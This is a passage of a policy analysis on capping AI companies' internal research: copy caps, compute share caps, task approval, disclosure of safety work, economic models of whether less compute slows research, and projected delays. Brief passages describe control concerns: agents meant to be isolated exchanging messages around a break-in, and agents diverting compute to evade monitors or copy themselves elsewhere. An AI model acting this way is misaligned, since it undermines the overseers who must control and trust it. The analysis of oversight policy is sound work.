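No copy cap appears in the main pacing proposals, including the AI Futures Project's four options from August, the five principles in Amodei's outline for a law, and IFP's plan. Larsen and Dean mention automated labour, which a copy cap would limit, as one of the inputs that a rule could reduce, but they chose to ration compute.

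The nearest thing to a copy cap is Anthropic's idea of limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic discussed this as an example of what companies could do once they track their compute, but did not adopt it. The company also estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20.

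That figure points to a weakness in the share cap, because a company could comply without switching off any agents. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the cap reduces capability research from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. If agents use 12% of the original 64%, they take up about 8% of the company's compute. The company could keep them all running and cut the rest of its capability research, mainly training and experiments, from about 56% of its compute to 11%. Agents' share of the research would then rise from 12% to about 40%.

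The cap would still slow the company down, because the agents could run far fewer experiments. But it would not reduce the number of agents inside the company, which may be some people's main worry. Limiting the agents' share of compute would reduce that number without requiring a definition of a copy. More efficient software would still let the company run more agents within the same share, so the regulator would have to lower the percentage from time to time.

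### How many agents can act together

The better reason to limit the number of copies is that many agents can do things together that one can't. For example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages around the July break-in.

A cap on a company's total number of copies is a poor way to prevent this. At 40 copies to a chip, 1,200 agents fit on 30 chips, so a total low enough to rule out a group of that size would come close to a full stop. A limit on how many agents can reach one another would make more sense. If no more than 50 agents could share files, a network or a message channel, the company in the example could still run its 400,000 copies in 8,000 separate groups. This would hold back little research, because most projects don't need more than 50 agents. But the limit would work only if the agents couldn't get out of their groups,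 and OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be separate. A cap on the total would limit the damage when the separation fails.

The number of agents also affects how many people are needed to supervise them. A person reads about four words, or roughly five tokens, a second, so it would take ten people to read everything that one agent writes at 50 tokens a second, and four million to read the output of 400,000 agents. In practice, supervisors look at results, samples and warnings from other models. If one supervisor could oversee 20 agents this way, 400,000 agents would need 20,000 supervisors on duty, and a company with 500 supervisors could run 10,000 agents. A regulator could set the copy cap at a multiple of the number of trained supervisors, so that a company could add agents only as fast as it added people to supervise them.

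The number of copies is an imperfect measure even of how much supervisors have to check. If each agent works twice as fast, each supervisor has twice as much to check, though the number of copies hasn't changed. The regulator would also need to limit agents' speed, or count actions instead, such as commands run and experiments started. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do, which is closer to what a supervisor needs to know than the number of copies.

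*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also emphasises what agents do. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. It recommends that by the time agents automate most internal research, a company should be able to detect any agent that starts an unauthorised training run or uses excessive inference to look for ways around safeguards. It suggests monitoring and compute limits on experiments, among other tools, but does not suggest limiting how many agents a company may run.

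### Approving tasks

A rule about tasks avoids the problem of counting. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, called for a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval is. Suppose a manager tells a group of agents to improve the training data for the next model. The manager has approved the project, but the agents will make thousands of decisions that no person has seen. If the manager has to approve each command instead, the agents will spend most of their time waiting. A useful rule has to fall between these two extremes, for example by requiring approval for every training run above a certain size and for every change to the next model's training data.

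*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a board of technical experts that might give such approval. The paper imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, and runs it as a single project. The board, with legal authority from Congress, would set red lines on how much authority AI systems have in automated research and approve or reject any expansion of their permissions. Requirements for human oversight would increase as AI sped up the research.

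A regulator could apply the same idea to private companies with a list of approved tasks. Agents might be allowed to repair crashed jobs, write tests and summarise results, while people decided which experiments to run. Any task not on the list would need the board's consent. IFP's plan instead restricts only the kinds of research that the government names. A list of approved tasks is safer when a new kind of task appears, because agents can't do it until the board has reviewed it. It is also much more frustrating to work under, and a board that met once a month would soon have a backlog of requests.

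Unlike a compute cap, either kind of list can keep AI out of work that uses very little compute. At 2,000 tokens a second, a chip can write a 100,000-token research plan in 50 seconds. If the plan contains a much better training method, those 50 seconds may matter more than thousands of chip-hours of routine experiments. Westover and Sheffield's definition leaves out this kind of work.

There is some evidence against ignoring compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements in pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Among improvements that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, which suggests that compute matters more as the field matures. But Barnett also used the data to study how compute caps would affect innovation, and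 is sceptical of relying on caps alone.

The work that takes the least compute is also the easiest to hide. A researcher can ask a model for a new training method in the middle of a permitted conversation about a bug, and remember the answer without writing it down. A task rule would probably stop a company from handing its research planning to thousands of agents, but it would not stop its staff from asking for advice.

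The rule also has to work even if the agents try to get around it. Clymer and colleagues warn that an agent could divert compute intended for experiments to finding ways past its monitors or copying itself to other machines. The company's records would still show an approved experiment.

### Where capability research ends

A task rule that bans AI from capability research has to define that research, and so does a share cap. Larsen and Dean include all compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even compute for safety work that also helps capabilities.

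Under the scheme, a company would keep a record of every job on its chips. For a research job, the record would name the person responsible, the code and the datasets. It would also identify the agent that started the job, and any jobs and agents that the job started. Without those links, it would be easy to lose track of a job's purpose. For example, an agent on a safety team might start a second agent to prepare data, and the second agent might start a training run. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and other work.

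Larsen and Dean use a narrower definition when they describe the categories that a company would publish. There they exclude research with "minimal" effects on capabilities and internal inference without "significant" ones. The difference matters because almost anything useful that an AI company does, even fixing the office network, has some positive effect on capabilities. They say the exact wording isn't very important, as long as a company can't use the exempt compute to improve capabilities a lot.

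That is reasonable for a share cap, where a few mislabelled projects make the real limit slightly looser or tighter than the official one. It works less well for a ban on tasks. If a regulator wrongly labels a safety project as capability research, a company under a share cap can still carry it out with part of its allowance, but under a ban its agents have to stop working on it.

Some of the work that's hardest to classify is also among the most common.

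**Faster inference.** An engineer who halves the cost of running a model makes the product cheaper for customers, but also doubles the work the company's research agents can do, as in the example of the 10,000 chips. This work clearly counts as capability research under Larsen and Dean's wide definition, even if the engineer is in the product department and has never worked on training.

Companies use evaluations both to check whether models are dangerous and to decide how to train them. For example, a company might test whether a finished model can write dangerous malware, or give 20 partly trained models a coding test to find out which training method works best. The same test could serve either purpose, depending on who uses the results and for what. Larsen and Dean would sort evaluations by their effect on capabilities, but a single test run can inform decisions about both safety and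 training.

Some safety methods also raise capability. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to catch models that cheat on programming tests. Their models become more honest, and reinforcement learning works better because a model that can't earn a reward with a fake solution has to learn to write a real one. Under the wide definition, the whole project counts against the capability allowance. A company close to its limit would have to choose between this project and one that only improves capabilities, and might well choose the second. The definition could therefore discourage some of the safety research that companies are most willing to do.

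Gan's economic model suggests that this overlap matters for policy. Among the rules Gan tested that give safety a constant share of compute, committing the compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. A regulator would like to commit early, so it has to consider the overlap.

Westover and Sheffield would exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but are willing to drop either exemption if people can't agree on how to apply it. Without the safety exemption, safety researchers would have to compete with capability researchers for the same capped compute. They already seem to get a small share. EconoTimes reported that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in the July week that Anthropic measured.

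### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The safety floor in the AI Futures Project's August proposal is meant to avoid the need to decide which work is really about safety, because a company would have to publish the work either way. If the company developed a better training method instead of doing safety research, it would pay for all of the chips while its competitors got the method for free.

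Requiring a company to publish the results of its safety compute removes the gain from being ahead of competitors, which is probably most of the incentive to cheat, but the company still benefits from using any method it discovers. Suppose a company spends $10 million of its safety compute on a disguised capability project. If it keeps the result secret, it gains $50 million worth of customers from its rivals. If it has to publish, the rivals use the method too, no customers move, and the company has lost $10 million. But if the method also saves every company $15 million in training costs, the project is worth doing even with publication, and all the companies get faster at once, including those in China.

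The group would therefore raise the minimum from 5% to 25% only once the research seemed to produce progress on safety without too much progress on capabilities. If companies also had to spend 70% of their compute on customers throughout, they could put at most 30% of it into capability research, openly or in disguise, at either stage. But the amount of this research they could keep secret would fall from 25% of their compute to 5% when the minimum rose.

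The company in Larsen and Dean's illustration spends 4% of its compute on research with little effect on capabilities. For a company like this, the 5% minimum would change very little at first apart from the publishing. The 25% minimum would require about six times as much of this research.

The drawback is that some of the most useful safety research depends on secrets. To find out whether a monitoring method works on a company's latest model, researchers need that model and the code that runs it. A company that has to publish everything will be reluctant to let them use either. It might give them an older model and public code instead, and the results might not apply to the systems people are worried about.

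METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn shows how much useful evidence companies may want to hold back. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may well have been right, since competitors would have learned how to speed up their own research from the same facts that METR used to judge how fast Anthropic's was going.

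The AI Futures Project suggests a compromise to address this problem. Companies would publish all results and code by default, except for categories that the regulator had approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions in individual cases. The auditors would see the complete records and would insist that the company publish any progress on capabilities. They would therefore have to judge what counts as such progress, which brings back some of the classification that publication was supposed to replace.

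The group considers another version about as good as this one. The safety research would stay inside the company, and auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The regulator would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would protect the company's secrets, but the auditors would have to estimate a gain that the company itself may not know.

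Plan A, the group's proposal for an agreement with China, includes a much more radical form of publication. Everyone could see nearly everything that any AI researcher could see, and anyone could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, argues that this would make rules far easier to write, because they wouldn't have to cover every edge case in advance. For example, several companies say they don't intend to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, but nobody has defined "too much". If the training code were public, outsiders could see what a company had done and object. The company's competitors would have the researchers best able to spot a violation and the most reason to report it.

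The author says METR doesn't get such openness. For its report on risks at the frontier companies, METR had to justify each question by an obvious link to the danger of misaligned AI, and couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. That makes it hard to discover problems nobody has thought of yet. A compute cap has the same limitation, since a record of chip-hours shows almost nothing about what the research found.

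But complete openness would destroy most of the value of the companies' trade secrets and give away much of the American lead. It makes some sense as part of a deal in which China also opens its laboratories. It would be very hard to defend as part of a domestic cap, and Planned Obsolescence expects that governments will have to settle for something more limited.

Larsen and Dean ask for much less. Every two weeks or so, a company would publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as having little effect on capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. A disguised project that used 10% of the compute for all projects classified this way would have about a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. One that used 1% would have a 26% chance, rising to 84% over six reports, or about three months. The company would write the descriptions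 itself, so an auditor would still have to check that they were true.

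## Whether less compute means slower AI research

Auditing a company's chips is worthwhile only if taking chips away from researchers slows them down. Research needs labour (the thinking, planning and coding that people and AI agents do) and compute to run experiments. Tadepalli treats each as useless without the other, because an experiment needs both an idea and chips to test it on. But a company can partly substitute one for the other. A team with few chips can plan each experiment more carefully or try an idea on a small model first, while a team with plenty of chips can run every variant and keep the one that works. The effect of a cap depends on how much labour can replace compute.

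### A formula for labour and experiments

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is effective research effort.
- K is compute for experiments.
- L is labour, from people and AI together.
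- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of compute relative to labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent.
- ρ (rho) is σ in a form that keeps the formula short.

The inputs can replace each other when σ is above 1, but both are needed when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

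Suppose γ is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit of each input, so F is 1. It then uses agents to raise its labour to 100 units without buying more chips for experiments. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and effort rises to (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and effort rises only to 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. Even infinite labour couldn't raise it above 2, because the company would be waiting for experiments.

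### What each kind of cap would do

A cap reduces the inputs. Suppose agents have already raised the company's labour to 10 units while experiment compute has stayed at 1, and a regulator then halves one or both.

| What the regulator halves | Fall in research effort if σ = 2 | Fall in research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 40% | 8% |
| Compute for experiments | 14% | 48% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

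The first row shows roughly what a cap on internal inference alone would do, ignoring its effect on reinforcement learning. If experiments are the bottleneck, the company loses 8% of its research effort, which it might hardly notice. The loss is much larger if labour is the bottleneck. With 10 units of compute and only 1 of labour, halving the labour would cut effort by 48% even at σ = 0.5.

A cap on all capability research reduces both inputs, and halving both halves effort whatever the value of σ. That is a strong argument for the broader cap, since a regulator doesn't know σ. If the company had already divided its chips well between experiments and agents, it would also gain little by changing the split. Its human researchers would keep working, but that makes little difference once agents do most of the work. If people supplied a tenth of the labour in the example, the falls in the last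 row would be 46% and just under 50%.

Halving research effort may slow progress by less than half. Whitfill and Wu write the speed at which methods improve as θ × A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of current methods, F is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) shows whether better methods make further improvements easier or harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The square-root rule used in the earlier comparison with China corresponds to a λ of about a half, if both inputs to research effort grow with a company's compute. Halving both inputs would then slow progress by about 29%.

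### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies' purchases changed with prices. Over the past decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two can replace each other, companies should have bought a lot more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Headcounts come from the data firm PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages come partly from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, though they consider 2024 a borderline case.

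The first version of the model uses total research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which means compute and labour can easily replace each other. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

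The results conflict because the two versions use different prices. Suppose the price of an hour on a chip falls to a tenth of what it was, relative to wages, while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment at 1% of the largest scale then costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over this period, either because compute got cheaper, as in the first version, or because they couldn't do without experiments that had become more expensive, as in the second.

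The second version fits the idea that a method is useful only if it works at large scale, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company can run the same every year, though that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which must account for some of the very close fit.

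*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. The estimate that final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute is also almost the reverse of the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias their results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

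The best way to find out whether less compute slows AI research would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could do this in an afternoon, and the answers would be more current than data that end in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

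### Whether research could take off on a fixed number of chips

An absolute cap would hold a company's compute constant while its methods kept improving. Economists have studied a similar situation, usually without considering caps, to find out whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, explosive AI progress is very unlikely if σ is below 1. Research effort then has a ceiling no matter how many agents the company runs, so progress can explode only if φ is above 1, meaning each improvement makes the next one easier. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ and λ add up to more than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible.

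People who think experiments are the bottleneck in AI research have the least reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but the most reason to expect that limiting compute for experiments would slow research. People who fear an explosion usually think abundant AI labour can make up for scarce experiments, so they should expect less from such a limit. They can still support a cap on all capability research, because the AI agents doing that labour also need chips.

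In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson gives the main argument that bottlenecks may come too late to prevent an explosion. He starts by noting that if labour and compute have equal weight and σ is below 1, unlimited labour can multiply the speed of research by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
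|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI had pointed to an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, unlimited numbers of the best conceivable researchers would make it only about six times faster without more compute. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible, because such researchers could design far better experiments, stop failures early, run smaller tests and optimise every piece of software. Manufacturing offers fewer such opportunities.

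He also doubts that the manufacturing figures apply. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The figures measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever they have most of, and AI agents might do so in days.

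Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, and better methods let them run each experiment with less compute. Whitfill and Wu counter that, in their second version, better methods also improve the company's largest model, so the number of experiments the company can run near that level stays the same. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress in methods didn't slow down. That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, though the companies were also hiring quickly at the time.

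He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which means a bottleneck would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines a software explosion as a gain, in under a year and without new hardware, equivalent to having at least 100,000 times as much training compute.

His range for σ suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on limiting only one input. In the example with 10 units of labour and 1 of compute, halving labour would cut research effort by 24% to 29%, and halving experiment compute would cut it by 29% to 35%. Either cut would slow the company noticeably, but much less than halving both.

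Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI speed up AI research, without estimating σ. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling the efficiency of a company's methods adds about 4.5 points to its model's score. Progress can keep accelerating on fixed compute if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, because a 4.5-point gain then roughly doubles research productivity, which is enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. They put the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about half. The 9% figure is below the threshold, but they think it has been rising.

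They describe the calibration as very rough. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that shortages of data, training compute, inference or experiments could each make an acceleration fizzle out, but that they had no overwhelming evidence for any of these. An acceleration could also be temporary. For example, if the software that runs calculations on chips already achieves 50% of the best possible speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. After that, progress depends on other parts of the work, where AI may help less.

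### Too many agents for the work

Even if labour can replace experiments, a company may not be able to use all the labour it has. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that extra labour speeds up research only as far as a company can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times.

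AI research has the same limits. Each step of a training run needs the result of the step before, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million agents would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. Avoiding duplication is especially hard for copies of the same model because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

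Companies can raise this limit, for example by developing better ways to coordinate teams of agents. If coordination improves as fast as the supply of agents grows, the limit does not affect an explosion. If it improves more slowly, an explosion takes longer, or progress settles at a higher but constant rate. Agents have some advantages over people. For example, a new agent can start with all the knowledge that existing agents have. Trammell says economists have barely studied how much these advantages help. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

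The first agents removed by a cap on copies or internal inference might add little to research. If a company runs 400,000 agents but can coordinate only 100,000, a regulator could remove three quarters of them without slowing research. Under a cap on all capability research, the company could also avoid a slowdown by switching off its redundant agents first and using their chips for experiments. To slow research, either cap has to be tight enough to make the company switch off agents that do useful work.

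### Anthropic's acceleration

Until recently all of this was theoretical, because AI did too little research for anyone to see its effect. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

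METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Across all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Still, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

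If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If better methods used to supply half to two thirds of the progress and now account for all of the acceleration, they must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI. Researchers also need experiments to find better methods. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of 4 to 9.

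Cotra thinks the factor may now be about 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, because faster progress has used up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, though such reports are easy to inflate. In a July note, METR (2026) applied the CES formula to labour, with coding as one input and researchers' other work as the other. If coding was half the work and σ is 1, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would make its researchers only about 2.8 times as productive.

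In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the doubling rules out the strictest bottleneck views. If σ were 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the speed at which methods improve, yet Cotra's arithmetic suggests that they may be improving faster than that. A bottleneck could still appear later, which Davidson always thought was more likely. He now thinks an explosion is somewhat more likely than he did before, but says it "still could go either way".

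His argument holds only if Anthropic's compute hasn't accelerated too. He says it hasn't, but Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to extra compute. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour quadruples and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If compute quadruples too, it becomes four times as fast. So a company with much faster researchers gains a lot by buying them more chips, and progress could double in speed with a modest rise in both.

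Anthropic's compute records would show who is right. METR saw them and concluded publicly that nothing yet seems to prevent a further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The answer matters less for a cap than for forecasting an explosion. In Tadepalli's formula, halving labour alone slows research by 32%, halving compute alone by 27%, and halving both by 50%. Only a very strict bottleneck would make a cap on agents useless, and the METR result makes such a bottleneck less likely.

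### Google's different answer

Other companies may differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI was automating some of the work, but people were still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google attributed the model's better-than-expected score to more compute and organisational investment.

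A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a lot changed in those weeks or he meant AI that helps people build its successors without speeding up the whole process much. A company's measured trend is better evidence than an interview remark, but at this pace it can go out of date within a month or two.

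Google's October explanation is encouraging for advocates of a cap. If extra compute lifted Argon above the trend, taking compute away should leave later models below where they would otherwise have been. But if Google's agents haven't sped up its research much, a cap on internal inference alone would barely slow Google, though it might slow Anthropic a lot.

### More from the same chips each year

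A fixed number of chip-hours can produce a more capable model each year, because better model designs, data and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

The best-known estimate of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites it as showing that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

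Newer estimates that include the later stages of training are higher. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3.5 times a year and another, from 2026, of 10 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimated about 10 times a year by finding models that matched earlier ones with less compute. But individual cases ranged from 2 to 400 times, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Three times a year is a reasonable and probably cautious working figure. Nobody outside the companies can measure the current rate well, because estimates of compute for models released since 2024 are poor.

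At that rate, an absolute cap loosens quickly. Suppose a company must cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%, and the cap then holds that amount of compute constant. If efficiency triples each year, the company could train the same models as before the cut after about 16 months. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it would need less than eight months. A 15% share cap would loosen sooner than an absolute one, because the company's stock of chips grows too. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the total number of AI chips. A company whose stock grew that fast and whose efficiency tripled each year could train the same models as before the cut in under eight months, though it would still be well behind where it would have been without the cap.

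These calculations assume that efficiency would improve as fast under a cap as it did without one, which is unlikely. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, methods improved threefold each year while companies' research effort, in people and experiments, also roughly tripled. If that effort stops growing, progress in methods should slow down unless better AI makes up the difference. An absolute cap would therefore slow the efficiency gains that weaken it, while a share cap would let research effort keep growing with the company.

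Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years with what the same discoveries achieve in small models. In training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that better chips would bring in the same period. Most of the measured gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing the size of a model with the amount of training data. Both changes help large models far more than small ones. If future discoveries are similar, companies that couldn't increase the size of their training runs would benefit from fewer of them. They might also overlook some, because a method that only works at large scale looks useless in a small test.

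## How much time a cap would buy

A share cap can delay research by only a limited amount, however long it stays in force, because AI companies keep buying chips and the compute they may use for research grows with their total. If a company's compute never grew, a cap that halved the speed of research would make a one-year job take two years and a five-year job take ten, and the delay would keep growing with the length of the job.

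### Projections from the AI Futures Model

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research would cause a delay of about a year. The AI Futures Project makes such projections with its own simulation, the AI Futures Model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the simulation predicts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating coding. Lifland used the group's modelling to project the effect of waiting periods.

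| Rule | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| 15% share cap from January 2027 | About a year, to an intelligence explosion |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months to AI that can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |

The figures for waits are medians from very wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model. On these numbers, the cap gains two to three times as much time as the longer wait.

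The AI Futures Project also used its own modelling to reach its August finding that a nine-month lag slows progress less than the compute floors at first and more later. The group assumed that the floors began once AI had automated coding, and used the median assumptions of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

### Why a share cap gains a limited amount of time

A much simpler model helps explain the year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes the speed of AI progress with one equation:

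dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

- F is the capability of a company's best model. It is 0 when AI has automated coding and 1 when AI beats top experts at nearly all mental work. Gan calls the time between these points the takeoff period.
- x is the share of compute that goes to capability research.
- K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months in Gan's scenario.
- φ(F) (phi) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. It rises tenfold during takeoff because better models do research faster.
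- ε (epsilon) measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so four times the compute gives twice the speed.

Gan doesn't calculate the effect of a 15% cap, but the equation implies a limit on it. Take Larsen and Dean's imaginary company, which spends 64% of its compute on capability research. The cap cuts that share by a factor of about 4.3, or 2.09 halvings. If the company's compute doubles every six months, it makes up for the cut in 12.6 months, when 15% of its chips provide as much compute as 64% did on the first day.

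Now suppose that the company did no research at all during those 12.6 months. From then on, it would always have the research compute that an uncapped company had 12.6 months earlier. According to the equation, it would repeat the uncapped company's progress exactly, 12.6 months late. A real company would get some research done in the meantime, so it would always be less than 12.6 months late. In general:

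maximum delay = doubling time × log₂(old share ÷ new share)

Neither ε nor φ appears in this formula, so the limit is the same whether research depends on compute a little or a lot, and whether or not AI speeds up its own development. But ε does affect how soon the delay approaches the limit. At ε = 1/2, the cap first cuts research speed to √(15/64), or about 48%, of what it was. Speed then recovers as the company adds chips.

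An absolute cap has no such limit, because the company's research compute never grows. The next table gives the delays that follow from Gan's equation if an absolute cap holds research compute at 15% of the total compute the company had on the first day.

| When an uncapped company reaches a milestone | Delay under a 15% share cap | Delay under the absolute cap |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 4.7 months | 9 months |
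| After 12 months | 7.4 months | 24 months |
| After 18 months | 9.1 months | 47 months |
| After 36 months | 11.4 months | 214 months |

The absolute cap has the same effect as a share cap that a regulator halves every six months. One country alone couldn't keep the absolute cap in place for as long as the lower rows imply, because China would need only about a year to catch up. But the column shows how much of the compute behind AI progress a share cap leaves in place. To gain up to two years with a share cap, a regulator would have to cut research from 64% of compute to 4%, and to gain up to three years, it would have to cut research to 1%.

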